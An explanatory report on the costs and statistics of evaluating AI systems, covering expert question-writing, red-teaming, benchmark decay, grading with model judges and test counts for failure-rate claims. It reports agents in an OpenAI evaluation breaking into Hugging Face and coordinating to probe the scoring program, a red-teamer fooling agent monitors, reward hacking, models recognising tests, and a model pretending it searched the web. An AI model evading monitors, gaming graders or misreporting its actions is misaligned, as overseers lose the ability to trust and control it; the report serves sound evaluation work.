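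### Questions, red-teaming and trials with novices

The cost of a hard question depends on how many drafts the tester has to throw away. As an invented example, suppose an expert who charges $150 an hour takes four hours to write a question, and two other experts at the same rate each spend an hour checking the answer. Each draft then costs $900. If the tester keeps half the drafts, a usable question costs $1,800. If current models can answer most of the drafts and only one in five is hard enough to keep, a usable question costs $4,500.

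Some evidence on the hourly rate comes from companies that recruit experts for AI work. Mercor's *ML Engineer (Coding Agent Experience)*, an advertisement for people to review code written by AI agents, lists $85, presumably per hour. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who worked through the platform micro1. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more, so a specialist who normally earns $120 an hour would get $162 to $180. micro1 sells expert labour, so it benefits if buyers believe experts are scarce. Its clients presumably also pay its margin on top of these wages.

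AI models can't yet take over the most skilled part of this work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the results. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the designs useful.

In *red-teaming*, people try to make a system misbehave or to get around its safeguards. The tester pays for skilled time without knowing how many problems it will uncover. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement lists a salary of $286,000 to $503,000, so each week of such work would cost about $5,500 to $9,700 in salary alone.

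An *uplift trial* measures how much a model helps people. The tester assigns participants at random to work with or without the model, or with one of two models, and compares the results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot trial in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight.

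Trials with novices matter most for dangerous skills, where the worry is that a model could help an amateur do what used to take an expert. Their cost depends mainly on the size of the effect the tester wants to be able to detect. If a share *p*₀ of people succeed without the model and *p*₁ with it, the number of participants needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

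To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 29 people per group. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, it needs 196. Assuming participants are paid $30 an hour for eight hours, their pay would total about $14,000 in the smaller trial and $94,000 in the larger one. Recruitment, supervision, any laboratory space and expert graders would add to that. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) divides an evaluation into design, implementation, execution and documentation, and participants' pay falls almost entirely under execution.

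### Building and maintaining environments

An agent's test environment needs tools, data and a way to reset everything to the same starting state before each rollout. Most of the cost is engineers' time. Three months' work by two people on METR's advertised salaries would cost $143,000 to $252,000.

Research on neural network design offers an extreme example of doing a lot of computation upfront so that later tests need very little. Researchers used to train each candidate network to see how good it was. NAS-Bench-101 trained a large collection of networks in advance and published a table of the results for other researchers to look up. According to Hugging Face, producing the table took more than 100 years of computing time on a TPU, Google's AI chip. Without it, each comparison of search methods would have taken anywhere from one GPU-hour to more than 100. But the table only covers the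 networks in that collection, just as a driving simulator can only test a car on roads that someone has modelled.

Environments also need repairs. Ten months after METR published its original suite of 170 tasks, it had removed 15 and changed 53, together 40% of the suite. It had also added 73 tasks. METR usually changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or they were easy to *reward-hack*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work.

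At the same time, METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. A shared framework spreads maintenance across many users, but switching made extra work for METR. It had to check whether the move changed the scores, and found that two of five models had done significantly better under the old software. It produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available or would have needed substantial changes to their scaffolds.

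### Isolation

A test environment also has to contain the agent, which can be hard. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated at OpenAI for six days. According to noze's summary of its findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. Of these agents, 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Of the transcripts METR examined, 7% were spoofed.

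These findings suggest that a tester has to pay for barriers separating the agents from the internet, one another and the grader, for logs the agents can't alter, and for someone to watch the agents during the run. Isolation also makes realism more expensive. An agent without internet access can't download software or read online documentation, so the tester has to provide local copies or accept a less realistic test. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* covers similar incidents at two developers besides OpenAI.

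Evaluators also have to keep attackers out, because they have access to models that criminals would like to use. METR (2026) described two attacks in an August security update. In March, a researcher's web application exposed a key to METR's account with a model developer. Over three weeks, attackers used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000, more than twice the estimated base pay for all of METR's original human baselines. The theft was harder to notice because the developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and because its staff were used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens. METR also had no way to put a spending limit on the key. In May, other attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information, and an initial scan found no evidence that agents in its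 own evaluations had hacked anyone.

METR responded by hiring a security lead, planning to hire a full-time security engineer, buying more help from an outside consultancy and separating its public applications from its internal systems. It did not publish what these cost. Most of the costs are fixed, so they add more to each evaluation when an evaluator runs few of them. If security costs $400,000 a year, it adds $20,000 to each evaluation for an organisation that runs 20 a year, and $80,000 for one that runs five.

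### Exact checks, experts and model judges

Even an exact check, which costs almost nothing per rollout, can leave a lot of work for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that about 1,000 automatically scored runs should take a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and several reviewers check the runs that look like reward hacking. Exact checks can also be too generous. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than using automatic tests.

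The expert grader with the highest hourly rate can cost the least per solution. When Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to the repository problems, contractors took an average of 8 minutes per solution and maintainers took 3.5. At $100 an hour, a contractor costs about $13 per solution, and a maintainer would cost less than that at any rate below $229 an hour. The maintainers' scores were also much more consistent, correlating at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for the contractors.

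Model judges are useful when an exact check is impossible and there is too much work for experts to grade. OpenAI's *PaperBench* tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A language model decides whether the agent has met each of 8,316 criteria, about 416 per paper. Hugging Face reports the costs for an agent built on OpenAI's o1, with either o1 or the smaller o3-mini as the judge. In a cheaper version, Code-Dev, the agent writes the code but nobody runs it.

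| Version and judge | Running 20 papers | Grading 20 papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, o3-mini | $8,000 | $1,320 | $9,320 |
| Full, o1 | $8,000 | $16,600 | $24,600 |
| Code-Dev | $4,000 | $200 | $4,200 |

The full version also needs a GPU for 12 hours per paper, which adds about $360. Grading with the small judge costs $66 per paper, a modest part of the total, but grading with the large one costs about $830, twice as much as running the agent. OpenAI created Code-Dev because many groups can't afford the full benchmark, but it measures less, since an agent's plausible code for an experiment can still fail when someone runs it.

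Experts would probably cost more than either judge. If an expert charged $100 an hour and needed two minutes per criterion, grading one paper would take almost 14 hours and cost about $1,390. Grading all 20 would cost about $27,700.

### Validating a model judge

A cheap judge is a bargain only if the tester knows how often it is wrong. To find out, the tester has experts grade a sample of the same work without seeing the judge's decisions, and then compares the two. This produces two numbers: the share of good work that the judge passes, *a*, and the share of bad work that it passes, *b*. If the true pass rate is *p*, the judge will report

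$$m = a\,p + b\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, and reports a pass rate of 41%. The true rate is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 30%. Without the experts' grades, the tester could not know that the reported rate was 11 points too high.

For PaperBench, a tester could draw 20 criteria from each paper and have two experts each grade all 400. At two minutes per grade, this would take about 27 hours in total and cost $2,700. The real cost would be higher, because the experts would also have to read the papers and the agents' code. Validation could still save money, because using o1 instead of o3-mini as the judge adds about $15,300 to every evaluation, and the tester can use the experts' grades to check whether o3-mini is good enough.

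The second expert shows how much experts disagree, and that disagreement limits how well anyone can measure the judge's errors. If METR had validated a judge against its contractors, some of the errors attributed to the judge would have been made by the contractors.

Validation is mostly a fixed cost, but the tester has to repeat part of it when the judge or the system under test changes. A new model may write more persuasive wrong answers, which would raise *b* and make the old correction too small. Model judges may also be poorly suited to some subjects. In METR's recent tests, according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

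### How tests lose their value

Even a well-built test stops being useful when every leading model passes it. Esposito and Zhang describe this as depreciation. In their model, the discriminating power of a test item, meaning how well it separates the leading models from one another, is

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c_t)\,(1 - z_j)$$

Here *θⱼ* is the difficulty of item *j*, and *cₜ* is the capability of the leading models at time *t*, on the same scale. The function *φ* is highest when the two are equal and falls as the gap between them grows, because an item gives little information if all models pass it or all fail it. The last term, *zⱼ*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the item has leaked into training data or how much developers have tuned their models to it.

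For example, with a bell-shaped curve, *φ*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2), a secret item of difficulty 6 has a power of 1 when the leading models are also at 6. When they reach 8, its power drops to 0.14, or to 0.07 if the item has also half leaked. The curve is symmetric, so the item's power was also 0.14 when the models were at 4. A tester can therefore make a suite last longer by including some items that no model can solve yet.

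The benchmark's value is the weighted sum of its items' discriminating power. In the model, halving this sum doubles the random error in a score. Keeping items secret slows the sum's decline, so Esposito and Zhang recommend protecting the questions while publishing how the benchmark's owners write, check and retire them. Secrecy also adds work. Before METR can test a model with openly available weights, for example, it has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and doesn't retain the private tasks.

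Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacing worn-out items gets more and more expensive. A new item is useful only if its difficulty is close to the models' current capability, *cₜ*, so it costs about *C*(*cₜ*), where *C*(*θ*) is the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty *θ*. They assume that *C* rises with difficulty and is convex, so each further step in difficulty adds more to the cost than the last. If *C*(*θ*) were $100 × *θ*², going from difficulty 5 to 6 would add $1,100, and going from 6 to 7 would add $1,300.

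The accelerating cost is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. The micro1 data offer limited support for it. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This shows that harder work pays better at a given time, but not how the cost of a useful item changes as models improve. A premium of that size would also raise the cost of a question much less than a drop in the share of usable drafts from one in two to one in five would.

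Testers can also avoid paying experts to invent hard tasks by reusing old contests, as MLE-bench does, or existing programs, as MirrorCode does. These tasks come with a way to check the answer. They are probably less suitable for testing judgement in law or medicine, where experts may disagree about the answer. Replacement costs will probably rise in those fields, but it is unclear how fast.

### The cost per model tested

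A shorter useful life raises costs even if new items are no more expensive than old ones, because fewer models share the fixed cost. If a suite costs *F* to build and lasts *L* years, and its owner tests *m* models a year, spends *u* a year on upkeep and pays *M* to run and grade each model, then

$$\text{cost per model} = \frac{F}{mL} + \frac{u}{m} + M$$

Suppose a suite costs $500,000 to build and $50,000 a year to maintain, and its owner tests ten models a year at $10,000 each.

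| Useful life | Models tested | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | $31,667 |
| 1 year | 10 | $65,000 |
| 6 months | 5 | $115,000 |

METR's first suite did fairly well on cost per model. METR used it to measure 33 models, so the estimated $253,000 in base pay for human baselines comes to about $7,700 per model. With only ten models, the cost per model would have been $25,300.

Tests can become outdated quickly. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models overtook people within 18 months of its release. METR released its enlarged suite in January 2026, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite could still measure weaker models, but after a little over three months it was becoming unreliable for the strongest ones.

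Spending more on upkeep can be cheaper than building a new suite. In the example, if doubling upkeep to $100,000 a year made the suite last two years instead of one, the cost per model would fall from $65,000 to $45,000.

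## How many random tests a claim about failure rates needs

A tester who wants to claim that a system rarely fails can work out the number of tests before running any. Suppose the airline agent wrongly cancels a booking in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that one random test goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a system that fails as often as *p* would rarely get through all *n* tests. A tester who sees no failures can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. Solving for *n* gives

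$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The table prices these tests at $1.84 each, the average cost of a rollout on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $550 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,500 |
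| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $55,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $551,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | $5.5 million |

A tester needs only 119 tests to support Zhao's example of a claim worth paying for, that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/*p* tests instead of 3/*p*.

These are the smallest possible numbers, and they are enough only if no test fails. A system whose true failure rate is a tenth of *p* still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/*p* tests. Allowing one failure takes about 4.7/*p* tests, and allowing two takes about 6.3/*p*.

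### What the rule assumes

The formula counts only independent tests. If a team runs 300 tasks 100 times each, it has 30,000 results but has tested only 300 situations. An agent that always fails in one situation out of 1,000, and never in the others, would have a 74% chance of passing all 30,000.

The tests must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. This matters a lot because failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found three cases in which a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. In one, the model kept making mistakes when a certain fraction was 2/7. A generator that never produced 2/7 would have missed most of that model's failures, however many tests it produced.

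A system may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

If the grader detects only half the failures, the tester needs twice as many tests to support the same claim. If it wrongly fails one good conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, and someone has to rule out each one before the tester can claim that there were no failures.

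Finally, the count restarts at zero when a developer changes the system, even to fix a failure the tests found, unless there is good reason to think the old results still hold. Failure rates can also shift within a single deployment. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this.

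OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 shows how much a realistic assumption about the grader can weaken a claim about failure rates. After the release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the zero-failure rule, this would exclude any new kind that occurs in more than 1 in 233,000 conversations. But they assumed the audit would detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With those assumptions, the audit could exclude only new kinds that occur in at least 1 in 35,000 conversations.

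### Cars and aircraft

The same problem came up earlier with self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

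Stronger claims take much longer to test. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a tester needs to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A test with an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, if they really are, would take 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate, and they could drive that far in two months.

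At NASA, Butler and Finelli concluded more generally in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing alone cannot establish that software is reliable enough to control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. If the software may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a system that just meets that limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

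They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as showing the original claim directly.

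Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive an input in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. Many AI products resemble this case, since a tester can simulate thousands of conversations at once. Money, rather than time, then limits the number of tests. At $1.84 a test, ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would cost $5.5 billion.

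Other specialists in software reliability broadly agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

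### Evidence from outside the tests

One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that developers don't start from complete ignorance. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked their calculation points out that developers take many precautions before a car drives on the road. The useful question is therefore how much road driving adds to the confidence developers already have.

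Suppose a team is 90% sure that its agent almost never fails, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that causes one failure in 10,000 conversations. If the team runs 24,000 tests, at a cost of about $44,000, and sees no failures, the probability of the flaw drops to 1%. This is far cheaper than three million tests, but only because the team assumed that a flawed agent would fail fairly often. If the flaw would cause one failure in 500,000 conversations, the same drop takes 1.2 million tests and costs $2.2 million. The team also needs a basis for its initial 90%. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

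Another reply is to argue from the system's design. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend building critical systems so that engineers can prove important properties mathematically and analyse reliability with a simple model of a few components. The airline could make its booking software reject every cancellation that the policy forbids. It would then have to check that software, which is much easier than running millions of conversations to see whether a customer can persuade the agent to make a forbidden cancellation.

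Such arguments are weaker when they depend on multiplying probabilities. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 1,000, and a monitor misses one mistake out of 1,000, so together they let through a mistake in one conversation out of a million. Supporting this claim with 3,000 tests of each requires 3,000 mistakes to test the monitor on, and collecting that many real ones takes about three million conversations. If the team invents mistakes instead, it assumes that the monitor catches real ones equally well. That assumption resembles the one that failed for Knight and Leveson's programs, because a situation that confuses the agent may also confuse the monitor.

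A third option is to release the system gradually and treat early use as a test. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, with developers, insurers, governments and consumers sharing the liability, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. An airline that sends 1,000 conversations a day to its new agent gets 30,000 real ones in a month, without simulating customers. But customers bear the failures, and the airline has to notice them. Testing this way is reasonable when the failure is a wrongly cancelled ticket, which the airline can restore, but not when it could kill people.

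Developers can make such a release more informative by publishing forecasts first. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with older models, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. Across three releases, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. They predicted that the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming every rate would match the previous model's, although they did better on most categories where the rate changed by at least half.

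### Telling two models apart

A buyer choosing between two models needs to know which one fails less, and this usually takes fewer tests than ruling out a rare failure. If both models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* (2026) gives the smallest gap that a tester will detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With *n* tasks and disagreement on a share *d* of them, the gap *δ* is

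$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

If two models get different results on 12% of tasks, a tester needs about 1,050 tasks to detect a gap of three percentage points in their pass rates. Running both models on the same tasks would cost about $3,900 at $1.84 per rollout. If each model instead got its own random set of tasks and they passed 80% and 83%, the tester would need about 2,600 tasks per model. With the 50 airline tasks, and results that again differ on 12% of them, the smallest detectable gap is 14 points.

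Many published rankings are based on too few tasks. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing requests in twelve languages, has 322 test items. Its top five systems disagree on only 3.6% of them on average. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the smallest gap the benchmark can detect between such systems is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8. Each language has about 26 items, so if two systems disagreed on a quarter of them, the gap would have to be 34 points to be detectable. The benchmark therefore doesn't rank systems by language.

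Correlated items make the effective number of tests smaller still. If a tester runs each task *m* times and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same task, the number of independent tests is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on editing long program files, ran 36 tasks 13 times each. The denominator ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome, so the 468 results gave only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones. Questions about the same document or bugs from the same program can be correlated in the same way. *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates how many items a comparison needs, adjusts for this correlation because treating repeated samples as independent makes the error look too small.

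Repeating each question still helps when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run. In a worked example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), retold in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), sampling more answers per question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Repeats average out the randomness in the answers, but only new questions reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

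### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a failure is too rare to appear in any affordable test, a tester can try to extrapolate from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, so Jones and colleagues measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, which can be tiny but above zero. They converted each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

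Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who asked each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that goes wrong about one time in ten.

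In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

Jones and colleagues checked the method's forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and they assumed that users would keep sending the same kinds of queries. The line is fitted to only ten points, so it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. Most of the experiments measured only the probability of one particular bad answer, which takes a single pass through the model. To count any useful answer as a failure, they had to sample at least 100 answers for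 each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation also applies, because the ten riskiest test queries may show no sign of a different kind of failure that appears only in very rare situations.

Later work has mostly tried to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They then counted an answer for less if the altered copy was more likely than the original to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have. Angell and colleagues also found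 that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test with one wording per request can be badly misleading.

Kim and colleagues estimate that random sampling would take about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. They used mathematics problems generated from templates. By learning which template values caused failures, sampling those values more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. In a case where failures were less concentrated, they needed 3.7 times fewer. The templates let them list every possible input, which nobody can do for customer conversations.

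The newest method requires only sending prompts and reading replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they say the probabilities allow controlled comparisons between models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

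### When to stop testing

Before testing a claim about a failure rate, the tester should fix the number of tests and the number of allowed failures. Otherwise, the tester can keep starting over until a good result appears. Suppose the claim is that a system's failure rate is below *p*, but the true rate is exactly *p*, and the tester starts a new campaign of 3/*p* tests after every failure. Each campaign has a 5% chance of ending without a failure, so the chance that at least one of ten campaigns ends without a failure is 40%.

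A plan can allow one failure if it divides the 5% error between two stages. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester runs 36,900 tests and makes the claim if there are no failures. If there is exactly one, the tester continues to 55,700 tests in total and makes the claim if there are no more. A second failure at any point ends the testing without the claim. A system with one-tenth of that failure rate has a 90% chance of passing this plan, compared with 74% under the plain zero-failure rule. The first stage costs about $68,000, and both stages together cost about $102,000.

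A team with a fixed budget can calculate the lowest failure rate it could claim. For $10,000, it can run about 5,400 tests, and if all of them pass, it can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,800. If that would not be enough for the decision at hand, the team should gather evidence another way.

For a comparison between models, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises calculating the sample size before commissioning the evaluation and adding a margin, because a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how much the results vary. Stopping as soon as one model pulls ahead would too often pick a winner that isn't actually better.

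A tester looking for new failures needs a different rule. In ordinary software, random tests gradually stop reaching new parts of the code. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, show how to calculate, before testing starts, an upper limit on the number of tests needed to reach that point. They checked the limit on 7,198 pieces of Java code and a simulated self-driving car. They note that testers often rely on judgement or stop after a fixed time. The method is harder to apply to a language model, which runs much the same code whether its answer is good or bad.

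The failures already found can be used as a substitute. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If 2,000 simulated conversations reveal 20 kinds of failure, and six of those occur only once, the chance is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. Finding the next new kind would then take about 330 more tests, or roughly $610 at $1.84 each, and whether to run them depends on what another finding is worth.

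## When directed tests are cheaper than random ones

A directed test costs more than a random one because a person or program must first work out where to look. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much more it can cost before random testing becomes the better choice. They wanted to explain why systematic methods had rarely done much better than random ones in thirty years of research on ordinary software.

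### Böhme and Paul's model

The model divides all possible inputs into groups. The inputs in a group either all pass or all fail with the same error, so one test is enough to check the whole group. Nobody knows in advance which groups fail. For the airline agent, one group might contain every request to cancel an uninsured basic-economy ticket after the first 24 hours.

A random test uses an input chosen by chance and costs 1 unit. The input often falls in a large group that the tester has already covered. A systematic test, which is an idealised directed test, always uses an input from a group the tester hasn't covered, and costs *c* units.

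The tester wants to reach "confidence" *x*, here meaning that a share *x* of all inputs lies in groups tested at least once. If none of those groups failed, the program works on at least that share of its inputs. This differs from 95% confidence in a claim about failure rates, which allows for the chance that a random sample is unrepresentative.

The calculation is simplest for *k* groups of equal size. The systematic tester needs *xk* tests, which cost *cxk*. After *n* random tests, the chance of having missed any particular group is about e^(−*n*/*k*), so the random tester needs about −*k* ln(1 − *x*) tests. Systematic testing is therefore cheaper if

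$$c < \frac{-\ln(1-x)}{x}$$

This gives a break-even cost of 2.0 to cover 80% of inputs, 2.6 for 90% and 4.65 for 99%. The break-even cost rises because random tests increasingly fall in groups that earlier tests have already covered.

If the groups differ in size, the break-even cost depends on the sizes, which the tester doesn't know. Böhme and Paul therefore derived an upper limit for any mix of sizes, valid when *x* is at least 63%:

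$$c < \frac{1}{e\,x\,(1-x)}$$

For *x* = 0.9, the limit is 1/(2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than about 41 milliseconds. A slower method should do worse than random testing on any program. Staying under the limit doesn't guarantee that a method will do better, since with equal groups it would have to take less than 26 milliseconds.

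Böhme and Paul also ran 24,000 simulations with 1,000 groups, 20 of which contained errors, and four patterns of group sizes. For 99% of inputs, the formula gives a limit of 37, but the break-even cost in the simulations never exceeded 7. The formula can therefore rule out an expensive method, but its limit is too high to justify buying one.

### Covering inputs and finding errors

A method that needs more tests than random sampling to cover most inputs can need fewer to find errors. Suppose 10 large groups hold 95% of all inputs and 990 small ones share the other 5%. About 30 random tests would cover 90% of inputs, while systematic testing, which treats all groups alike, would need about 900. But if the errors are in the small groups, only one random test in 20 lands where an error could be. Almost every systematic test does, so each is worth about 20 times as much for finding errors.

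In the simulation with the most uneven groups, 10,000 random tests found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors on average. A systematic test could cost up to 100 times as much as a random one and still find at least as many errors for the same money.

For a budget that pays for *N* random tests, the limit for finding errors is

$$c \le \frac{N/k}{1-(1-q)^{N}}$$

where *q* is the share of inputs in the smallest group that fails. Böhme and Paul give the example of a program with a million possible paths, the rarest of which a random input takes once in 100 million tries. The tester has one hour to exercise as many paths as possible, and a random test takes 10 milliseconds. The systematic tool is the better choice only if it takes less than about one second per test.

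### Why directed testing suits expensive systems

The cost *c* covers everything a test needs, including running the system and grading the result. If a random test costs *u* in total and the analysis for a directed test adds *a*, then

$$c = \frac{u+a}{u} = 1 + \frac{a}{u}$$

A dollar of analysis can therefore add little to the cost of testing or make it too expensive, depending on what it costs to run the system. The table uses test prices from earlier examples.

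| System under test | Random test | Directed test | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulated chat | $0.0016 | $1.0016 | about 630 |
| Typical agent rollout | $2 | $3 | 1.5 |
| Most expensive code-fixing agent | $32 | $33 | 1.03 |

For the chat system, random testing is much cheaper unless the failures are extremely rare. With equal groups, directed testing is cheaper for the $2 agent at any target above about 58% of inputs. Chance and colleagues compared random and directed tests in a driving simulator.

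The model leaves out fixed costs, which also belong in the comparison. If the directed method needs a $10,000 behavioural model, running 1,000 tests adds $10 to the cost of each and raises *c* for the $2 agent from 1.5 to 6.5. With 20,000 tests, it adds $0.50 per test, and *c* is 1.75.

### How well the model fits AI systems

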